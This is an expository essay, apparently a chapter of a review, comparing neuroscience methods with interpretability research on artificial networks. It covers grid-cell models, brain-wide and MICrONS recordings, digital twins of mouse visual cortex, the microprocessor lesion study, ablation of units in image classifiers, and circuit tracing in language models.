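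The reason lies in the mathematics of the output, which Sorscher and colleagues had already worked out. Describe each simulated place field as a bump of width σ₁ minus a wider and shallower bump of width σ₂, and break this pattern into waves across the floor. A wave with k radians per centimetre has strength

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

The strength is zero at k = 0 and greatest where

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

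Hidden units can reproduce the output most efficiently with waves near this value of k. If activations cannot be negative, the best combination is three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, k is about 0.08, the waves are 78 centimetres long and the lattice points are about 91 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles that distance. With a simple bump, the second term disappears, so the strongest wave is the flat one at k = 0, which does not set a spacing.

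None of these steps involves velocity or path integration. The shape of the place fields, which the researcher chose, determines the lattice and its spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that recorded place cells do not have the required rings of inhibition. They also pointed out that an animal's grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, whereas these networks typically had one spacing, set by the chosen width of the place fields.

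In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already specified the conditions for triangular grids, and that grids appeared in Schaeffer's own simulations where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in *Disentangling fact from grid cell fiction in trained deep path integrators* (2023) that this conceded their point, because if grids need a particular output code as well as the task, the task does not explain them. They also tested the theory on trained networks and found its predictions suggestive at best. The two sides largely agree about when grids appear, but disagree about whether the conditions are a discovery about the brain or an assumption the modelers built in.

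Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case on the original question of whether path integration calls for grid-like units. They produced many networks that path-integrate without such units, and each is a counterexample to the claim that the task calls for them. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi does not support the claim either, since it guarantees shared axes only to the extent that a task needs them. Even when a network has grid-like units, they may not do the integrating. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells* (2023), Schøyen and colleagues removed units from a trained network. Path integration suffered when they removed units with striped, band-like maps, but not when they removed the units with the highest grid scores.

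Sorscher and colleagues' theory still holds as a conditional statement. If a downstream area needs a code of a certain shape, and firing rates cannot be negative, then triangular grids are an efficient way to supply it. Physiologists can test the first condition by looking for that shape in the neurons that grid cells project to. Other ways of producing grids have appeared since. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) gets them by rescaling the velocity input so that equal steps across the floor cause equal changes in the network's activity. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves obtained grids with several spacings from a self-supervised loss based on ideas about what a good code for space requires.

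Several models produce the same grid-cell lattice, so producing it is not evidence for one over the others. Distinguishing them requires a measurement for which their predictions differ, such as how the lattice spacing changes when the enclosure is stretched, or which abilities an animal loses when its grid cells are silenced. Most explanations of why a network resembles the visual cortex have not been tested this way. Dobs and colleagues' division between face and object channels comes closer than most, because it appeared in a network with no built-in face channels and silencing the channels had the predicted effect. Given the grid-cell findings, a further check would be to vary incidental choices, such as the form of the output and the training settings, and see whether the division persists.

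## What can be measured in a network that cannot be measured in a brain?

Researchers who retrain a network can examine every unit in the new copy, which no physiologist can do with a brain. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives six reasons why his work on networks seemed so much easier than a neuroscientist's: a complete record of responses, the weight of every connection, fewer distinct units, optimised inputs, precise edits, and a network that all researchers can share. Some of these reasons now need correcting, partly because physiologists can record far more than they could in 2021, and partly because networks have turned out to be harder to interpret unit by unit than expected.

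### The six advantages

Researchers can run millions of pictures through a network and store every unit's response. The measurements contain no noise, the units don't tire, and researchers can return to exactly the same units a month later with a new question. The record covers only the inputs tested, so a unit that responds only to trams will appear to respond to nothing if the pictures contain no trams. Storage can also be a constraint. Over 100 million tokens of text, the feed-forward units of a medium-sized GPT-2 produce about 10 trillion activations, or 20 terabytes at two bytes each.

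A network's weights can show which units directly affect which others when recordings of their activity can't. Suppose units A and B are always active on the same pictures as a later unit, C. Their activations alone can't show which one drives C. But if A's connection to C has a weight of 2 and B's has a weight of 0, B has no direct effect on C, however well the two correlate. The equivalent for a brain would be its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, plus the strength and sign of each connection. Olah pointed out that even a complete connectome would not include the strengths and signs.

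*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* concludes that researchers can study every distinct unit in the early layers of InceptionV1, because there are only about 1,000, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex (V1). Weight sharing between positions explains part of this difference, since it often cuts the number of distinct units in such layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. But if V1 repeated every kind of neuron at 10,000 positions, it would still have 15,000 kinds. Studying every unit has proved less conclusive than Olah expected, because many units are polysemantic.

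Optimised inputs can show what causes a unit to respond, though the work of Geirhos and colleagues means that they need checking against natural inputs. Edits give more reliable evidence. Physiologists can use optogenetics to make chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, then silence or activate those neurons with light. In a network, researchers can set any unit to any value or change a single weight, then restore the network exactly.

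Everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets the same units, so other people can build on a finding about one unit by studying its neighbours. A neuron can be studied only while the animal lives and the electrode works, and its tuning may drift during that time. But researchers can share a network's units only if the developer publishes the weights, which the companies behind many of the largest language models don't do. The advantage is also limited to one particular network, because few of a language model's units recur in a copy trained from another seed. Olah adds that his experiments harm no animals and need no approval from an ethics board.

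He made a similar case to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference. An attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), agrees that language models are easier to study but objects that much of the audience wanted to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general. For them, the useful comparison is with what physiologists can now record.

### How much of a brain can researchers record?

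The widest survey of spikes comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes by 12 laboratories, in mice that turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. The abstract reports 621,733 neurons, but this total includes clusters of spikes from several cells. Stricter sorting left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or about 108 per insertion.

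A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the whole survey covers roughly one neuron in a thousand, spread over 139 animals. A typical session yielded about 165 well-isolated neurons, or some two per million. The map is brain-wide only when researchers combine the sessions. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, a paper on inferring the activity of areas that a session missed, used 20 sessions from the survey, each of which had recorded three to seven areas at once. Coverage within a session is improving. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a probe with 1,536 channels, four times as many as its predecessor. With two of these probes, the researchers decoded licking movements from populations in more than 20 regions of the mouse brain.

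Calcium imaging records more neurons in a smaller volume. The neurons carry an added gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, and a microscope scans the tissue for changes in brightness. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons this way, but only 14,504 responded reliably enough to analyse. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) also used calcium imaging. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recording from a single animal cited here, which comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks).

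| Recording | Neurons | Mice | Duration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-wide map (spikes) | 75,708 | 139 | 645 trials per session on average | 279 areas |
| *A simplified minimodel* (calcium) | 29,608 | 6 | 72 to 117 minutes of pictures | V1 |
| Wang and colleagues (calcium) | about 135,000 | 14 | sessions of about an hour | six visual areas |
| MICrONS (calcium) | 75,909 | 1 | 14 scans of about 84 minutes | parts of four visual areas |

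Imaging records the timing of neural activity imprecisely. Wang and colleagues sampled each neuron six to seven times a second, too slowly to show when individual spikes occurred. The microscope also reached only the upper part of the cortex, down to about 420 micrometres in most scans, and the mouse's head had to stay fixed.

### Activity and wiring in the same cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. MICrONS comes close to supplying it. Over about a week, the team recorded how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to videos, then cut the same block of cortex into 27,972 slices, nominally 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, with people supervising around the clock, and five electron microscopes took about six months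 to image the slices. Software traced the cells through the images and detected 524 million synapses. In a check against synapses that people had marked by hand, 96 per cent of its detections were correct and it found 89 per cent of the marked synapses.

The software also made mistakes in tracing the axons, which are long and thin. Correcting one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week. At one week per axon, one person would need about 1,600 years to correct the axons of the 84,035 neurons the team has separated from one another. Automated correction is reducing the work, but by September 2024 only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and not all of those axons were complete.

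The activity record is also incomplete. The microscope recorded only excitatory neurons, about 8,200 per scan on average, so most pairs of neurons were never recorded together. Experts matched 15,439 recorded neurons by hand to cells in the electron microscope images, and software has proposed matches for many more. Bae and colleagues follow one neuron with 1,412 outgoing synapses. They could trace 1,053 of these to a cell with a single nucleus, and 365 (26 per cent) to a cell whose activity they had also recorded.

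Olah's point about weights now needs qualifying. The images and the shapes of the cells usually reveal whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, so this kind of connectome supplies the signs of many weights. The size of a synapse gives only an indirect measure of its strength. Combining the neurons' responses with their wiring showed that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, which neither kind of data could have shown alone. A companion study found that this holds across the layers and visual areas in the block. Researchers have since reconstructed the wiring of an entire fly brain, but a mouse brain is several hundred times the size of the MICrONS block.

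### What a sample misses

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the neurons in an area respond to a concept, close to the estimate by Waydo and colleagues for the human medial temporal lobe. The probability that a random sample of n neurons contains none of them is

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

A sample of 100 neurons will contain no responsive neurons about 61 per cent of the time. The experimenter would need to sample about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. In a network with the same proportion of responsive units, the experimenter can measure every unit and so need not miss any responsive ones, provided that the inputs include the concept.

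The calculation also explains how physiologists find such neurons. If each concept has a 39 per cent chance of a responsive neuron in the sample, an experimenter who shows 90 concepts should find neurons for about 35 of them, but can't choose which 35. It is therefore much easier to find out whether a brain has a neuron for some celebrity than whether it has one for Jennifer Aniston, and failing to find a Jennifer Aniston neuron is only weak evidence that the brain lacks one.

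Real samples are rarely random, and if responsive neurons cluster, a probe is more likely to miss them. Suppose they all sit in a patch that fills 5 per cent of the area, where one neuron in ten responds. The overall share is still 0.5 per cent, but a probe placed at random misses the patch 95 times out of 100. When it hits the patch, it finds about ten responsive neurons, which could make them seem common everywhere.

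Sampling limits the study of connections even more, because the neurons at both ends have to be in the sample. An experimenter who records a random 10 per cent of the neurons in a circuit has both ends of only 1 per cent of its connections. Inputs from unrecorded neurons remain hidden, so two neurons that seem to drive each other may instead share an input from a third. In an artificial network, researchers can check for a shared input by tracing the weights back.

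### Experimenting on a fitted network

Physiologists can get some of these advantages by fitting a network to their recordings and experimenting on this "digital twin" instead of the neurons. This mainly saves time. Each picture shown to an animal yields one noisy measurement per neuron. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so changing one at a time to see how each affects a neuron's response would take about three and a half hours at four pictures a second, with no repeats. Backpropagation through a fitted network estimates all 50,176 effects in a single pass.

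Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used this method in mouse V1. They showed each picture for half a second while recording thousands of neurons with calcium imaging, then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. All the neurons shared its three convolutional layers, and each had its own weighted sum at the end. If c(x) is the list of outputs of the shared layers for picture x, the predicted response of neuron i is essentially

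r_i(x) = w_i·c(x) + b_i

The team used gradient ascent to find a picture that raised r_i, then returned to the same animal and showed it the result.

These pictures drove their target neurons significantly better than the best stimuli from linear models. Many did not look like the Gabor filters that textbooks associate with V1. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the best picture for some neurons was a checkerboard or a sharp corner. Physiologists who test V1 only with bars and gratings would miss these preferences.

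Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to design pictures that would control neural activity in V4 of the macaque. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data, describes the experiment. Three monkeys saw 640 greyscale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, each shown between 31 and 51 times, and the team modelled each recording site's responses using the internal activations of AlexNet. The team then synthesised pictures intended to raise a chosen site's activity as high as possible, and these pushed V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control whole populations, and report more independent control of the sites' activity than anyone had achieved before, though the method was "not yet perfect".

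"Naturally occurring" here can only mean the highest response to the natural pictures that the team tried, and 640 is a small sample of what a monkey might see. Researchers can test many more pictures on a digital twin. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 to screen more than a million natural pictures. An animal would need 69 hours to see a million pictures at four per second. The study also looked for the pictures that activated each neuron least, because a neuron that responds to most things may be easier to characterise by what silences it.

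### Content that only the model needs

In 2021, Olah objected to studying a neuron with pictures optimised on an artificial network. Such a picture contains whatever raises the network's activation, and some of that may be unnecessary to make the neuron respond. Showing the picture to the animal doesn't rule this out, because the necessary part could produce the whole response.

A network can predict a neuron's responses accurately and still mislead an experimenter about what the neuron prefers. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature a. In the training pictures, a second feature, b, has a correlation of 0.9 with a, and the fitted network predicts the response with (a + b)/2. If both features have the same variance, this prediction has a correlation of 0.97 with the neuron's response. But optimising a picture to maximise the network's output can vary the two features separately. If a² +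 b² may not exceed 1, the output is highest when a = b = 0.71. The neuron responds to that picture at 71 per cent of its maximum, perhaps more than to any natural picture, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it prefers a combination of a and b.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports a test of a fitted network's predictions about neurons in mouse V1. For each neuron, the researchers used the network to design a set of pictures that differed from the most exciting one but should also excite the neuron strongly. As controls, they altered the most exciting picture in random directions, keeping it closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than any of the designed pictures. When shown to the mice, the controls evoked only 55 per cent of the response to the designed pictures. The network had therefore learned something about which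 changes the neurons tolerate. The evidence is weaker for individual neurons, since the difference was significant in only 37 per cent of them, or 21 per cent after correction for the number of tests.

This doesn't fully answer Olah, because a random change disturbs the necessary parts of a picture along with any unnecessary ones. A direct test would remove one element at a time and show the animal what remains. Another option is to do without the fitted network. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) did this with an algorithm that proposed each new batch of pictures based on how strongly a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex fired to each picture in the last. But the pictures came from image generators, which limit what the search can find. If a generator can hardly draw an eye without a face, the search will produce a face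 even for a neuron that needs only the eye.

### A foundation model of mouse visual cortex

A twin fitted to one animal has little data to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the core and, for each new mouse, fitted only the parts that depend on the individual. One part uses the position of the mouse's eyes to estimate what it saw, and another adjusts for pupil size and running speed. The last assigns each neuron a location in the visual field and a weighted sum of the core's outputs at that location. Researchers use the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that can be adapted in this way.

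The team scored the model by correlating its predictions with recorded responses to new videos, then dividing the result by an estimate of the best correlation that noise would allow. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65 in all four test animals, while models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for roughly 42 per cent of the repeatable variation in responses.

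The twin also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, including moving dots and drifting Gabor patterns. Wang and colleagues then repeated classical tuning experiments on the twin and compared the results with those from the mice. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the sharpest orientation tuning in the twin, the median difference between the preferred angles in the twin and the mouse was 4 degrees. For the sharpest 43 per cent, it was 7 degrees. An experimenter could therefore measure orientation tuning on the twin and use the time with the animal for other experiments.

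They also built a twin of the MICrONS mouse, which is no longer alive. The mouse's 14 scans had provided an average of 42 minutes of training video each, and the shared core raised the median scores from a range of 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Anyone can now show this twin new videos and compare its predictions with the wiring of the real cells. The 512 weights that connect each neuron to the core also carry some information about anatomy. A classifier used them to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For 11 anatomical cell types, its accuracy was 32 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

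### Is the twin like a brain inside?

Accurate outputs don't guarantee that the twin works like the brain, but researchers can examine its internal units directly. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented moving gratings and flowing patterns to the model, as a physiologist would to an animal, and compared its units' responses with earlier recordings from the retina and V1 of mice. The model passes its input through ten convolutional layers, then a recurrent stage, and finally the readout for individual neurons.

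The recurrent stage came closest to V1, averaging 0.53 on four measures of similarity. The convolutional layers that Bertram and colleagues tested scored between 0.21 and 0.32, the readout stage 0.38 and the final output 0.48. These figures are hard to judge without knowing what one mouse would score against another, but the order of the stages is informative. The recurrent stage was also closer to the retina, at 0.40, than any of the convolutional layers, whereas the early layers should resemble the retina if the model worked like the visual system. Some units in the convolutional layers stayed strongly active whatever the stimulus, and the researchers found no counterpart to them in the retina.

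The readout stage also differed from V1 in that its units fell into separate clusters, one for each channel, with nearly identical responses within each cluster. The responses of V1 neurons vary continuously. The final weighted sums blended the clusters into a continuous range like that of V1, but too many of the modelled neurons responded only briefly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model is only a "partial digital twin" and suggest adding recurrence to its early layers and using fewer, more mixed channels in the readout. They tested a single model with a narrow set of stimuli. Wang and colleagues had trained that model only on responses from the cortex, so nothing in the training pushed its early layers to resemble the retina.

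The mismatch matters little for predicting how a V1 neuron will respond to a new video, but a great deal for silencing experiments, which this model can't reproduce in any case. Each modelled neuron is an output of the core and sends nothing to the others, so deleting one leaves the predictions for the others unchanged. Researchers can delete units within the core, but those don't correspond to identified cells. To predict the effect of silencing a neuron, a model would need connections between its modelled neurons, and recordings from animals in which experimenters had silenced some of the real ones.

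## Does access to every unit give understanding?

A physiologist who could record and silence every neuron in a brain would still have to work out how the neurons together produce behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods, with this level of access, to a machine that engineers already understand. The MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as an animal and three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

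Engineers explain such a chip in levels. Transistors, which are electrical switches, form logic gates, and gates form larger circuits, such as adders and registers (stores for a single number). An adder for two binary digits, for example, gives their XOR as the sum and their AND as the carry. The larger circuits carry out instructions that the chip fetches from memory one at a time. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this description.

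Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by leaving it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each of three games. When disabled, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Each of the 186 belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that one game happened to need while starting up, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. A different set of games would probably have given a different list.

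Other methods returned results that look much like those from brains:

- **Tuning.** Counting each switch from off to on as a spike, the team found transistors whose "firing rate" depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that they show has any direct role in setting that brightness.
- **Influence between regions.** Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
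- **Population activity.** The team compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

Many of these findings are true, but they don't explain how the chip computes. Part of the failure comes from the experiments, which covered only the first moments of three games. Jonas and Kording expected lesions to reveal more if the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation, and they thought adders would be easier to find if someone already knew to look for them. A processor is also a poor stand-in for a brain because it has far less redundancy. But they had complete data, so more data could not have helped.

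### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods but considers artificial networks a better testing ground than a processor. Many neuroscientists think of neurons as simple elements that work in parallel on weighted inputs, so networks satisfy most of the methods' assumptions. Someone analysing a processor also knows about adders and may credit a method with finding what they already expected. This is less of a risk with a trained network, because nobody designed the solution it uses.

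Without a known answer, researchers need another standard of success. Lindsay proposes that a method's result should suggest an experiment on the network, and that the experiment should come out as predicted. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on why a feeling of insight is not enough: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She grades outcomes in four steps: nothing interpretable, a vague intuition, a result precise enough to act on, and a result that an experiment confirms. For example, in a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy pictures, a method might separate a layer's activity into components related to the digit and components related to the noise. If this interpretation is right, removing the noise components should improve recognition. If recognition doesn't improve, the interpretation is plausible but unsupported.

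A method that passes this test may still fail on a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that many neuroscience methods have to work with a few noisy measurements, a problem that does not arise with networks. Lindsay accepts that networks are a poor test of methods for studying brain rhythms or shared noise. Failing the test does not rule a method out either, because superposition may make a network's representations harder to separate than a brain's. But if a method fails with complete, noiseless data, researchers need a specific reason to expect it to do better on a small sample of neurons.

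### Removing units from image classifiers

Researchers have used ablation to test a popular measure in neuroscience, the selectivity of a single neuron or unit. They held a unit's activation at zero for every input and measured how much worse the network performed.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it in three image classifiers, treating a whole channel as one unit. They used the same class selectivity index as Gale and colleagues. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though most of that effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units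 again mattered no more than others.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects curves responds to pictures of many classes, so it counts as unselective even though people can easily interpret it. The finding therefore applies to units that favour one class, a narrower group than interpretable units.

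Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the damage to each class separately. Their AlexNet sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to see in the overall figure.

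For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, much as picking a neuron's best stimulus exaggerates its selectivity. But chance doesn't explain which classes were hit hardest. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict each unit's worst-hit class from its responses. On two other copies, the classifier was right for up to 39 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess. Removing random mixtures of units also did less damage to individual classes than removing single units.

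The two results are compatible because removing a selective unit does damage that is concentrated in a few classes. When Zhou and colleagues removed units, the more selective ones caused a larger loss in the worst-hit class and a smaller loss in overall accuracy. This explanation works less well for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. They have only ten classes, so losing 23 points in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is much easier to notice.

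In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a scene classifier. Removing as few as 20 of a layer's 512 units could destroy the network's ability to detect a class. When they instead removed the other 492, accuracy on that class stayed mostly intact.

Bau and colleagues also found that the units that mattered to the most classes were the ones that best matched human concepts. This need not contradict Morcos and colleagues, because a unit can match a concept without favouring one class. Suppose a unit for trees responds equally to half of the 365 kinds of scene and not at all to the rest. Its class selectivity index would be only about 0.34, but its meaning would be obvious and many classes could depend on it.

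### Why redundancy hides a unit's role

Suppose two units, A and B, both have an activation of 1 when a bed is present, and a unit in the next layer turns on if A + B − 0.5 is above zero. With both units, the total is 1.5. Removing either one leaves 0.5, so the later unit still turns on. Removing both leaves −0.5, so it stays off. A and B each look useless when removed one at a time, although the network needs at least one of them to detect beds.

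Removing units cumulatively can reveal such backups. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units. But removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). In Zhou and colleagues' network, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

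Networks that perform well, which researchers most want to understand, may also have the most redundancy. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks forced to memorise shuffled labels were even more fragile. If removing a unit has little effect, this is therefore weaker evidence that the unit is unimportant when the network performs well.

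Ablation also can't show whether a network needed a unit while it was learning. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) addresses this by adding a term to the loss that discourages or encourages class selectivity throughout training. With a similar approach, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data. A trained network might therefore no longer need some units that were essential to its learning. Similarly, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) cites an experiment on cats in which destroying one group of neurons showed that they play a part in developing ocular dominance, the preference of visual neurons for one eye.

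### Silencing neurons with light

Optogenetic silencing is the closest equivalent in a living brain to ablating an artificial unit. Light stops the targeted neurons from firing within milliseconds, and they recover after it goes off, so experimenters can compare trials with and without their activity in the same animal. A brief flash is also too short for the brain to reorganise, as it may after a permanent lesion.

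Silencing neurons with light is less precise than setting one activation to zero. Experimenters usually choose the cells by type and location, so the light silences a group, and cells without enough of the light-sensitive protein may keep firing. More selective methods can aim light at individual neurons, but only in a small part of the brain at a time. Silencing one area also deprives others of their usual input, so an animal may fail at a task because a second area is working abnormally, even if the task does not depend on anything the first area computes. A similar doubt remains about Francioni and colleagues' experiment on teaching signals in mice.

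In a network, researchers can trace every change that an ablation causes, but they still have to choose what value counts as "off". Setting a unit to zero when its activation is normally about 5 may disrupt later layers, because they have never received that value from it. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero, even though using the average seems gentler. A unit's measured importance therefore depends partly on the replacement value. Silence is also not a neutral value for a neuron that normally fires steadily.

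### Limits that complete access does not remove

Because units can back each other up, researchers have to remove them in combinations, and there are too many to try. Each unit can be kept or removed, so n units have 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. A computer testing a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts such as greedy search, which removes the unit whose loss does the most damage, then repeats the process with the remaining units. Choosing 20 units from a layer of 512 this way takes about 10,000 tests, whereas the layer contains about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20. But the search can miss A and B in the example above, because removing either one alone doesn't do enough damage for it to be selected first.

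The same difficulty affects the search for a circuit, the set of units or features, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case. The search may be easier in trained networks, but no general method can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly.

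Interventions can also lead researchers to the wrong part of a model. In causal tracing, they add noise to part of a language model's prompt so that the model gets a fact wrong. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time to find which layer best brings back the right answer. If that layer stores the fact, changing its weights should be the best way to edit the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with several editing methods. Beyond the effect of layer choice, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. The link was weak even when the edit used the same noisy prompt as the tracing.

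The tracing results could still correctly identify where restoring activations brings back the answer. But they do not show that the fact is stored there, or that this is the best place to change it. Information can pass through a layer that does not store it, and a change in another layer can override the original answer.

A description can also fit one data set perfectly and fail on another. Suppose a unit's total is a + b, and a equals b in every picture in the first data set. The description "2a" is exact for those pictures, so even a complete record of their activations won't reveal the error. In a second data set where b = −a, the total is always zero, not 2a. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) report a real case in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified the internal representations of small transformers in ways that preserved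 behaviour on the training data, but the simplified models matched the originals less well on new kinds of input.

### Explanations that survived intervention

Complete access has nevertheless let researchers test some explanations rigorously. For example, the hand-written replacement for InceptionV1's curve units had to work inside the original network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes how Hilton and colleagues (2020) removed features from a game-playing agent, which made it blind to one kind of enemy but left its other abilities intact. Bau and colleagues let users add objects to pictures by switching on the matching units in an image generator.

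Researchers studying language models have done more than remove parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step and promoted the answer "Austin". When the team replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

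This is stronger evidence than an ablation that only prevents the right answer, because almost any serious damage could do that, but few explanations predict which new answer will replace it. The circuit consists of learned features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, rather than single units, so recording every unit was only the first step towards finding it. The team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

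Researchers can test an intervention only on the inputs they choose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees. A proof can cover every input within a stated range, which no number of examples can do. But even if a circuit is proven to behave like the full network, it may still be too complex for a person to follow.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

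Even a fully explained network may not help a neuroscientist. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence vs. neuroscience*, point out that AI and neuroscience use the word "interpretable" differently. AI researchers want to know how a model's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need the components to correspond to something in neuroscience, such as a brain area or the feedback between areas.

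Zhou and colleagues' bed unit is interpretable in the first sense, because they know what it responds to and which classes depend on it. To be interpretable in the second sense, it would need a known counterpart in a brain. A layer that closely predicts V4 activity is interpretable only in the second sense if nobody can say what its units compute. How closely a model's parts must correspond to the brain's depends on the model's purpose. A model of brain scans, for example, needs parts that stand for brain areas but not a unit for every neuron.

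Thompson regards many arguments over whether networks are good models of the brain as disagreements about what counts as progress in neuroscience. Someone who wants to predict recordings and someone who wants to know how a network produces its answers can judge the same network differently, even if they agree on every measurement.

The fields can still share methods. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* adapted network dissection, which labels artificial units with visual concepts, to describe the voxels in human brain scans. The researchers applied the method to networks fitted to predict the scans, so the labels are only as reliable as those predictions.

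Kar and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, AI researchers should favour methods whose explanations agree better with the primate brain. This is risky because, if a network solves a task differently from a monkey, an accurate explanation of the network would score worse than a false one that resembled the monkey's brain. Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing the parts of the network it mentions and checking whether the output changes as predicted.
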